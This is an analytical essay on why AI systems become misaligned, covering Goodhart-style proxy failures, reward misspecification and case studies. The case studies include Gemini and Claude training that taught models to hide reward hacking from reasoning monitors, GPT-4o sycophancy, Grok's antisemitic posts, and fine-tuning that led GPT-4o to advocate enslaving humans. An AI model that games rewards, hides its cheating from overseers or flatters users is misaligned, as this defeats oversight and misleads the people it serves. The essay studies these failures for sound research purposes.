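In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how close a system's values must be to human values. In their model, researchers release a system once its values pass a test of similarity to human ones. The system then optimises the world for its own values with ever greater power. A set of values is catastrophic if this process drives human value to its lowest possible level.

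One of their examples is a system that controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of making one train turn, and 0 to making both turn, because the trains would crash. Suppose the system agrees with people about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1. A powerful enough version of it will crash the trains.

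Cross and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, one wrong value is enough to make catastrophe possible. When outcomes vary continuously, catastrophic values can pass the test however strict it is. They prove this by adding a spike to human values at the worst outcome, so narrow that the test will almost certainly miss it.

Cross and colleagues also consider a system that cares about everything people care about but gives those features different weights than people do. A restaurant's AI system might care about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, as its owner does. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. This case addresses an objection that Cross and colleagues attribute to Neth (2026), whose *Against Proxy Optimization*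 discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only proxies that leave features out.

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues say. They call the spike not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. It would be odd for a system that had learned to route trains safely to value a crash above everything else. A tester could try all four settings of two switches, but 30 switches have more than a billion settings, so the tester has to rely on the system having learned something sensible about the untested ones.

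### When the score is right plus an error

Whether optimising a proxy is likely to help or hurt depends a lot on what its errors are like. Let V be the true value of an answer, X the error in its score, and U = V + X the score. Suppose V and X are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The developers generate many answers and pick one that scores 4.

Since V and X have the same distribution, on average each contributes half of the score, so the expected true value of the answer is 2. The score exaggerates how good the answer is, but the answer is still much better than an average one, whose true value is 0. The chance that it is worse than average is only about 1 in 430. More generally, the expected true value is the score multiplied by

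variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

Even if the error had nine times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 would imply an expected true value of 0.4, so selecting by a very inaccurate proxy can still help.

A normal distribution has light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns. The table below compares two kinds of error with the same variance; V is normal in both cases. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1.

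| Score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

A very high score could come from a very good answer or from a large scoring error. When the error is heavy-tailed, the large error is much more likely, so the highest-scoring answers are hardly better than average. Such scores are also more common. About one answer in 4,500 scores above 10 with the heavy-tailed error, compared with fewer than one in a trillion with normal error.

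*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results of this kind under more general conditions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the error is independent of the true value and has sufficiently heavier tails than the true value does, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to its ordinary average. If the error is independent and its tails are light enough, the expected true value grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

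They also examine a common safeguard, which penalises a model for moving too far from the one it started as. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original and being no more useful. It only has to occasionally produce an output whose score is far too high.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, the networks that predict which answers raters will prefer. The scores looked light-tailed on ordinary generated text, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found none high enough to defeat the safeguard. This is reassuring about heavy tails, at least for those two models, but the good result also requires the score's errors to be independent of an answer's true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. Suppose the score makes large errors only on ordinary answers, those with a true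 value between −1 and 1, and is exactly right about the rest. Nearly all the highest scores will then go to ordinary answers. Other researchers have found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually makes answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors that depend on true value are the reason.

### Gaps that are nobody's fault

Economists have long studied a similar gap between what people want and what they can specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement sounds complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

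Contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, writing down every contingency costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to all three in reward design. Designers overlook side effects, have limited time, and don't know how to measure or teach some of the things they want. Leaving a gap can also be sensible. Two companies may leave a term open because they will know more next year, and developers who plan to revise a reward do much the same.

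Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that misalignment is sometimes just a design error, but they call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". On this view, an incomplete reward is like the petrol car's pollution, which the engineers knew about but could not remove at a reasonable cost. If nobody could have written a better reward with the time and knowledge available, it seems wrong to say the plan was at fault.

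But an AI system can behave well even if its reward leaves something out. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, yet people who order peas usually receive them in good condition. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and custom fill in what the parties left out, so a seller knows without asking that rotten peas are unacceptable. They proposed that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

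*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to think that misalignment is unavoidable. Nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so developers can never reach a fully aligned end state. This is right if "fully aligned" means that no output will ever be wrong. But no employee is fully aligned by that standard either, and the size of the remaining departures matters more.

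The relationship between buyer and seller is an example of what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another. Among people, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a problem. An employee who wants exactly what the employer wants may still do the wrong thing if each knows something the other doesn't. LaCroix (2026) applies this to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, arguing that a system with a perfectly specified objective may still be misaligned because nobody can monitor or verify what it does, or because it serves one group at the expense of another.

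The point about groups strengthens the first premise, since even a score that perfectly measured what one company wants would only be a proxy for what everyone else wants. The point about monitoring is less convincing. If nobody can check a system's work, we may not know whether it is aligned, but that doesn't mean it is misaligned.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found a gap in a case where the designers could state exactly what they wanted. A network looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm, say 99 times as bad. Autor and colleagues compared the obvious plan, building that ratio into the training score, with training the network on an ordinary score and adjusting its predictions afterwards.

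The researchers trained the network five times each way and judged every version by the 99-to-1 score. The versions trained without the ratio did better, with an average loss about 7% lower. In a test with everyday photographs, where the weighting favoured cats, the loss was 27% lower. The final decisions improved less. They got about 6% better for pneumonia by the researchers' measure, but hardly changed for cats and did not change on average for two other chest conditions.

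This happens because training has to teach the network both to tell X-rays apart and to decide what to report. With the ratio built in, a network that has learned that an X-ray has a 10% chance of showing pneumonia should report about 92%. If it has learned that the chance is 50%, it should report 99%. These reports lead to the right decisions given what the network has learned, but they are so close together that building in the ratio weakens the reward for learning to tell a 10% case from a 50% case.

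This case doesn't fit the numbered argument, because the score was exactly what the designers cared about, rather than a proxy for it, and training on it still gave worse results by that score. The result may not count as misalignment. The network had learned less about X-rays without acquiring a different aim, which on Christiano's definition is a lack of skill. The problem is also easy to fix now that someone has noticed it.

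### How much misalignment

Even if the argument succeeds and training usually leaves a system somewhat misaligned, the system would not necessarily be dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. The system is misaligned because it has an undesirable goal, but nobody needs to worry about it.

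Thorstad disputes the argument that misaligned systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He grants that badly chosen rewards and goal misgeneralisation will produce some misalignment, but says a system would have to be much more drastically misaligned to disempower humanity. It might care far too little about whether people lose control of their future, or value something else so much that it would accept their losing control to get it. He finds no example of misgeneralisation close to that scale, and many known examples come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened.

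Cross and colleagues' theorems assume a system that optimises one fixed set of values with unlimited power. In their models, a tiny disagreement can be enough for catastrophe. Thorstad doubts that real agents behave much like this. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

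Much of this disagreement is about how hard future systems will optimise. If a system pursues its target only moderately, a small error in the target will probably do little harm, as with the recommender that someone stops halfway. If it searches an enormous number of options for the highest possible score, a small error can decide the outcome. Developers have some influence over this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting how strongly a system optimises when its objective may be wrong. One is the quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best 5% of actions instead of always taking the very best one. It will usually do good work and seldom pick the one action that exploits an error in the score. But a company that competes on results may be reluctant to accept even slightly lower performance.

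### Counting arguments

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to supply the missing step for one kind of misalignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can gain power later. Far more goals would give a model a reason to do this than would match what its developers intended. If all the goals that fit the training were about equally likely, the model would almost certainly end up with a bad one. This is the strict counting argument, but Carlsmith relied on a looser version. He thought the possibility of a model that behaves well only to gain power deserved substantial weight, because there seem to be so many ways to end up with one, unless we had some reason to think training would avoid it.

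The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network trained on 900 photographs of cats and dogs and tested on 100 new ones could label the new ones in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, all compatible with perfect performance on the old ones. Only one labelling is entirely right, and the great majority get about half the photographs wrong. If all of them were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. But trained networks do far better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

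This is a strong objection to the strict version. It is weaker against the looser one, which doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. But once we ask which goals training favours, the number of possible goals adds little support to the argument. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that machine-learning models tend towards simple functions, which might give a better estimate of the odds than counting goals. They add that the estimate would depend heavily on what counts as simple for a particular training process.

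A network can also carry both its abilities and the wrong goal into new situations. The coin agent ran skilfully through levels it had never seen but ignored the coin.

### Starting from human text

The robots in these mathematical models have no information about what people want beyond the score. A language model starts its training for results after pretraining on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people value and how they expect one another to behave. Its developers may therefore need only a score that steers the model towards something it has largely learned already, rather than one that covers everything they care about. This earlier learning may be AI's closest equivalent to the law and custom that fill the gaps in contracts.

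Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It listed sensible strategies for curing cancer, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

This shows that the model could interpret a badly worded instruction sensibly. But the default argument is mainly about the training score, which a model does not read or interpret. Training changes the weights in whatever direction raises the score. Even if a model can explain why nobody wants a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, training could still make it more likely to write one.

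Human writing contains plenty of fraud and cruelty, so pretraining also teaches a model how to behave badly. How much good behaviour survives presumably depends on how far later training moves the model. The penalty for moving too far should help, but Kwa and colleagues conclude that it can't fully explain why training on imperfect ratings has worked as well as it has. If pretraining is part of the explanation, its influence may shrink as developers do more training for results.

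Some researchers now think alignment is mostly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but says the problem is unlikely to be easy from here.

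If these judgements are right, serious misalignment is neither typical of the language models people use today nor unavoidable. They do not refute the claim about countermeasures, because companies put a great deal of work into making these models behave, and the results don't show how the models would behave without that work. A more direct test would be to train a capable model purely for results, without ratings for honesty and harmlessness, and see what it does. Even then, someone would have to decide which parts of ordinary training count as countermeasures. For example, developers pretrain models on human text to make them capable, but this may also make them safer.

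## Where the fault lay in real cases

AI companies have published accounts of several cases in which their models behaved badly. Some include enough detail to tell whether a particular step went wrong or the behaviour came from training that ran as planned.

Finding the fault is difficult partly because every event has many causes. A cause is anything without which the behaviour would not have happened, and a fault is a cause that was also wrong by some standard that applied at the time. When a fryer with a broken thermostat starts a kitchen fire, the oxygen in the air and the broken thermostat are both causes, but only the thermostat is a fault, because it was supposed to switch off the heat. A fault may be a point of failure, where a step departed from its own specification, or a design error, where people followed a bad plan.

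### Slips in the training program

The clearest slip happened in 2019, when OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a style that human raters liked. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters liked least. The raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

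The text was fluent because the bug reversed a second sign as well. The score was roughly

score = rating − penalty

where the penalty grew as the model moved away from the original GPT-2. Reversing the whole score gives −rating + penalty, which rewards the model for drifting into gibberish. But the bug also changed the sign of the penalty, which presumably made the score −rating − penalty. Training then rewarded the model for displeasing the raters and still penalised it for writing nonsense.

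In this case, the fault was in the code. The program gave the reward the opposite sign from the one planned, so the correction is obvious. The models OpenAI trained with the intended reward behaved much better, and raters preferred them to the original GPT-2 in 86% to 88% of comparisons.

The instruction about explicit text was also a cause, since without it the reversed reward would have produced something else. But the instruction was sensible and the raters followed it, so it was not a fault. It is less clear whether the researchers being asleep was a fault. OpenAI suggested that raters should have had something like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop a production line. The plan didn't call for one, so its absence was at most a design error.

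A second failure in the same project involved no bug. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons by raters, and it learned to copy sentences from the source text. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. OpenAI had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model.

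The raters even preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers thought were better. OpenAI suspected that raters who wanted to work quickly chose whichever summary copied. As far as anyone knows, the program worked and the raters did what OpenAI asked. The error was in the design, because the instructions didn't describe the summaries the researchers wanted.

Google made a more recent mistake when penalizing a model for taking shortcuts. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that the company had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model cheats in two attempts at a programming task by printing the expected answers, and its reasoning mentions the trick in only one of them. A penalty applied to the reasoning gives the other attempt a higher score, so training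 makes the model less likely to mention its cheating.

Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled during the run.

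In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the slip caused the concealment and that correcting the slip prevented it, but not that the correction stopped the hacking itself. So Google found a point of failure for the concealment but not for the hacking.

Anthropic has more than once made a similar mistake, accidentally training against a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the mistake affected about 8% of the training episodes for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, counts this as at least the second independent incident and blames the company's processes. That seems reasonable, because correcting one training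 run doesn't prevent the same mistake in the next. Whether the processes also had a point of failure depends on whether Anthropic's own rules required a check that somebody skipped.

### Instructions that Grok followed

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that ran before the language model received a post. The update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and mistakenly added retired instructions. xAI disabled Grok on X about 16 hours later.

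xAI experimented with removing the instructions to find out which ones mattered, and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI's full statement, reproduced on the website *groks instructies*, the company deleted all the added instructions and then simulated the threads that had triggered the problem, to confirm that it was gone.

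According to this account, a fault in the code caused the behaviour, and removing the fault stopped it. The evidence comes from xAI, which had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a stray update is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. But the account is specific, and the test on the original threads was the right one.

The model's training was probably a cause too. xAI said that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model, which is true of the update. But none of the three instructions mentions Hitler, and a differently trained model might have responded to them with nothing worse than rude jokes. Engadget also notes that Grok sometimes made Nazi references unprompted. Those posts fit less well with the idea that it was echoing its users, although they may have appeared in threads that already contained such material.

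Grok followed its instructions, so by that standard it was not misaligned, but it was misaligned with xAI's stated intent to give helpful and truthful replies. If xAI had added the same lines on purpose, Grok would presumably have written the same posts, but the fault would have been a design error and no step would have failed. We could not tell these cases apart by studying Grok, because the difference lies in what xAI meant to tell it.

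xAI may also have been at fault in how it managed changes to Grok. In May 2025, after Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised measures to stop anyone changing Grok's instructions without review. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what those measures were and whether xAI had followed a different testing process for its updates. If the July update bypassed the promised review, that was a second point of failure. But the update was a code change that inadvertently restored old instructions, so a review of edits to the instructions might not have caught it.

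### Changes that passed their tests

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o is harder to trace to a single step. In April 2025 the company updated the model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

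OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

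In an invented example of how this can happen, a candid answer scores 8 points on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. The overall reward is a weighted average of the two scores, with 85% of the weight initially on the main signal. Three proposed changes would each reduce that weight by 10 percentage points.

| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
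|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 7.55 | 6.30 |
| Any one | 75% | 7.25 | 6.50 |
| Any two | 65% | 6.95 | 6.70 |
| All three | 55% | 6.65 | 6.90 |

If testers try each change separately, the candid answer still wins. The flattering answer wins only when all three changes are combined. Undoing any one would reverse the result, so each change is a cause, but there is no reason to single one out as the fault.

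The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI judges its trials with users partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will look like an improvement in a trial that relies on their approval.

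The behaviour departed from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery. The model was malfunctioning in the broad sense that car engineers use, but OpenAI identified no step that had departed from the specification for that step. Its rules did not make the testers' doubts a reason to block the release, and it later changed them so that problems of this kind would be a reason to block one. Restoring the old version removed the behaviour but undid every change at once, so it didn't show which changes were responsible.

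The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug" (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). The account is as thorough as such a report, but programmers can usually point to the code that contains a bug. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reposted by a user as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), which describes a poor judgement about how to train the model.

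So the faults were design errors, one in the mix of rewards and one in the testing. The missing test is harder to excuse, because people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviours that contributed to a July 2026 incident involving its AI agents. Here too, the cause may lie in training, but the evidence does not establish that any step departed from its plan.

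### Confident false answers

Language models also hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, when no update has gone wrong. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that we should expect such answers from models trained in the ordinary way.

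Their statistical argument concerns pretraining, and it works even if the training text contains no errors. It compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Take a mixture of true statements from the text and an equal number of random false ones. We can use a language model to sort them by calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

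share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off occur in the model's output and in the training text. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 10% of such statements, at least 19% of its answers must be false.

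The proof works because both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output:

1. If a false statement is above the cut-off, the model will sometimes write it, with that probability.
2. If a true statement is below the cut-off, the model has underrated it. But a calibrated model writes low-rated statements as often as they occur in the training text. The low-rated true statements are too few and too improbable to make up that share, so false ones must supply most of the rest.

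Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it adjusts them to reduce the loss. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, simply rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss.

Birthdays are especially hard because they follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. For facts like this, the error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If 20 of every 100 statements of a birthday are the only mention of that person's birthday, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, about a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species new to her. Similarly, if about a fifth of the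 people a model is asked about are missing from its training data, and it states their birthdays as readily as its training text states birthdays, it will almost always get them wrong.

This argument covers only some hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version and found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, or about systematic facts like arithmetic. Other errors come from the limits of a particular model. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, correctly counted one.

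Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, and that training and grading only amplify it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. This example refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but few people would want such a limited chatbot.

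Later training could teach a more useful model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

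A large enough penalty for wrong answers reverses this. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score if 20% sure | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 95% sure |
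|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to use penalties like these and to state them in the instructions, so that the confidence required of a model is explicit.

Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic shows that guessing is the best strategy for getting marks, but not that test marks made the models guess. A test score can affect a model only if developers train on tasks with similar grading or choose the version that scores highest. Both are plausible, but the paper argues for them without testing them experimentally. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on ratings has reduced some hallucinations, so later training doesn't push only towards guessing.

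The Thing of Things post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* classifies hallucination as misalignment because models can write "I don't know" but training rewards them for guessing. A reader objected that "misalignment" would then cover any departure from ideal behaviour. The two halves of Kalai and colleagues' theory suggest different answers about whether hallucination is misalignment. A model that has never come across someone's birthday lacks information. But there is some evidence that models' internal activity carries signals of how likely they are to be right. If a model has a signal that its answer is probably wrong and still gives it confidently, it has learned a policy that its developers don't want.

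Pretraining did what it was supposed to do, and the people who wrote the tests marked them as they had planned. Pretraining has no obvious design error either, because a model that learned the training text less well would not be an improvement. The marking is easier to criticise, because deducting marks for wrong answers was a well-known alternative. Several national exams have done it, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

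### Whether a wrong objective is a point of failure

The table separates the two causes of false answers, because only one of them involves a fault.

| Case | Where the main cause lay | Kind of fault | Did correcting it remove the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | Code | Point of failure | Yes |
| Copied summaries | Instructions to raters | Design error | Not tested |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Training set-up | Point of failure | Yes for the concealment, not shown for the hacking |
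| Grok | Code that added old instructions | Point of failure | Yes, in xAI's tests |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Mix of rewards, and testing | Design errors | Yes, but the rollback undid every change |
| False answers from pretraining | Facts too rare to learn | None | Nothing specific to correct |
| False answers from grading | Marking of tests | Design error | Not tested |

When people say that the objective was wrong in cases like these, as they often do, they can mean either of two things. In the reversed-sign case, the objective in the program differed from the one the researchers had chosen, which is a point of failure. In the copied-summaries case, the program contained the objective the researchers had chosen, but they had chosen badly. That is a design error rather than a point of failure, because every step went to plan.

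GPT-4o's reward did not depart from the Model Spec, even though the Model Spec discouraged flattery, because that document describes how the model should behave, not how much weight each reward should have. The mistake was in the plan rather than in how it was carried out. If OpenAI had had a rule limiting the weight of users' ratings, and somebody had broken it, the wrong objective would have been a failure to follow the plan.

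An objective that departs from a plan is also much easier to correct. The researchers in 2019 knew which sign they had meant to use. Nobody knows in the same way whether a chatbot should lose 1 point or 9 for a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. A high penalty suits a chatbot that gives medical advice better than one that helps with a pub quiz.

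Sometimes the fault lies in the training environment rather than the stated objective. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit loopholes in their training tasks. The researchers found that this can happen even when the reward is correctly designed. If any reward that can be earned through a loophole counts as badly designed, then "the objective was wrong" means only that training rewarded something unwanted, and an engineer would still have to find out whether to change the reward or close the loophole.

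Under this distinction, a careless developer who writes no rules for training will never have a point of failure, while a careful one who writes detailed rules can have one by breaking them. The absence of a point of failure is therefore weak evidence that a developer was not to blame. For example, training a chatbot on users' approval without checking whether it flatters them can be negligent even if no rule required the check.

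## Whether "misaligned" explains a system's behaviour

When nobody can find a step that went wrong, people may still say that a model behaved badly because it is misaligned. This may only restate that it behaved badly. In Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. They congratulate him for answering that it has a power to cause sleep, though this only describes the effect again.

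Saying that a model deleted a customer's files because it is misaligned may mean only that it did something unwanted because it tends to do unwanted things.

Großmann's warning that misalignment can become a catch-all explanation is a different objection, about the target. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" can mean what the user said, the user's broader goal, the result they expected, or a result they would have approved of. So after almost any bad outcome, someone can name an intention that it went against. If a coding assistant deletes the log file that an auditor needs, we can say the user never intended to lose it, but if it keeps the logs and the disk fills up, we can say the user intended to free some space. Since we could call either outcome misaligned, the label doesn't explain why one happened rather than the other.

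Writing down the target beforehand answers Großmann's objection but not Molière's. If a company has a rule that the model must never delete a file less than a year old, anyone can check whether the model follows it, but finding that the model broke the rule doesn't explain why it did.

### What opium's power to cause sleep explains

The candidate's answer gives us some information, because it implies that the opium put the patient to sleep, rather than the late hour or the dull company. Philosophers call a tendency like opium's tendency to cause sleep a disposition. Citing a disposition explains more if it lets us predict new behaviour, if we can find its basis, and if acting on that basis changes the behaviour.

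Opium's power to cause sleep now meets all three standards. We can predict that a large dose will also slow the patient's breathing. The main active ingredient is morphine, which acts on particular receptors in the brain. Naloxone, a drug that blocks those receptors, can wake the patient. The candidate knew none of this, but later researchers could look for the power he had named.

To explain a system's behaviour, "misaligned" has to help us predict kinds of behaviour we haven't already seen from it. Anyone who has seen a model delete files can guess, without the word, that it may delete more. The word would be more useful if it let us predict that a model deleting files is also likely to lie about its work.

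### Bad code and broader bad behaviour

There is good evidence that one kind of bad behaviour can sometimes predict a very different kind. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was code with a security hole, given without comment or warning.

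After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues used another copy of GPT-4o to judge the answers to eight such questions, and it rated 20% of them as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50% after fine-tuning. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

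Three comparisons help to show what caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained one group of models on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. A third group learned from the same insecure code as the original models, but in these examples the user had asked for code with security holes, for instance to teach a class. None of these groups became misaligned in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because it shows that the insecure code was not enough by itself.

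The models trained on insecure code usually went on refusing harmful requests and gave malicious answers to harmless ones, whereas the models that learned to comply with harmful requests did roughly the opposite. This suggests that the insecure code did not simply switch refusals off. The comparison helps to answer one of the paper's referees, who thought the effect of the insecure code unsurprising because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

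These comparisons give some support for using the word "misaligned". In all three, the model gave users what they had asked for, even when the request was harmful. Only the original training taught it to give them something they had not asked for and would not want. This mismatch between behaviour and a target predicted which models would go wrong in other ways.

The pattern has an exception. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, leaving that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Getting 666 does not harm a user who asked for more numbers, but this training also produced some emergent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that number sequences from a misaligned model can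 have this effect even after researchers remove the numbers with known bad associations. Judging the training answers against what users wanted would not have predicted either result.

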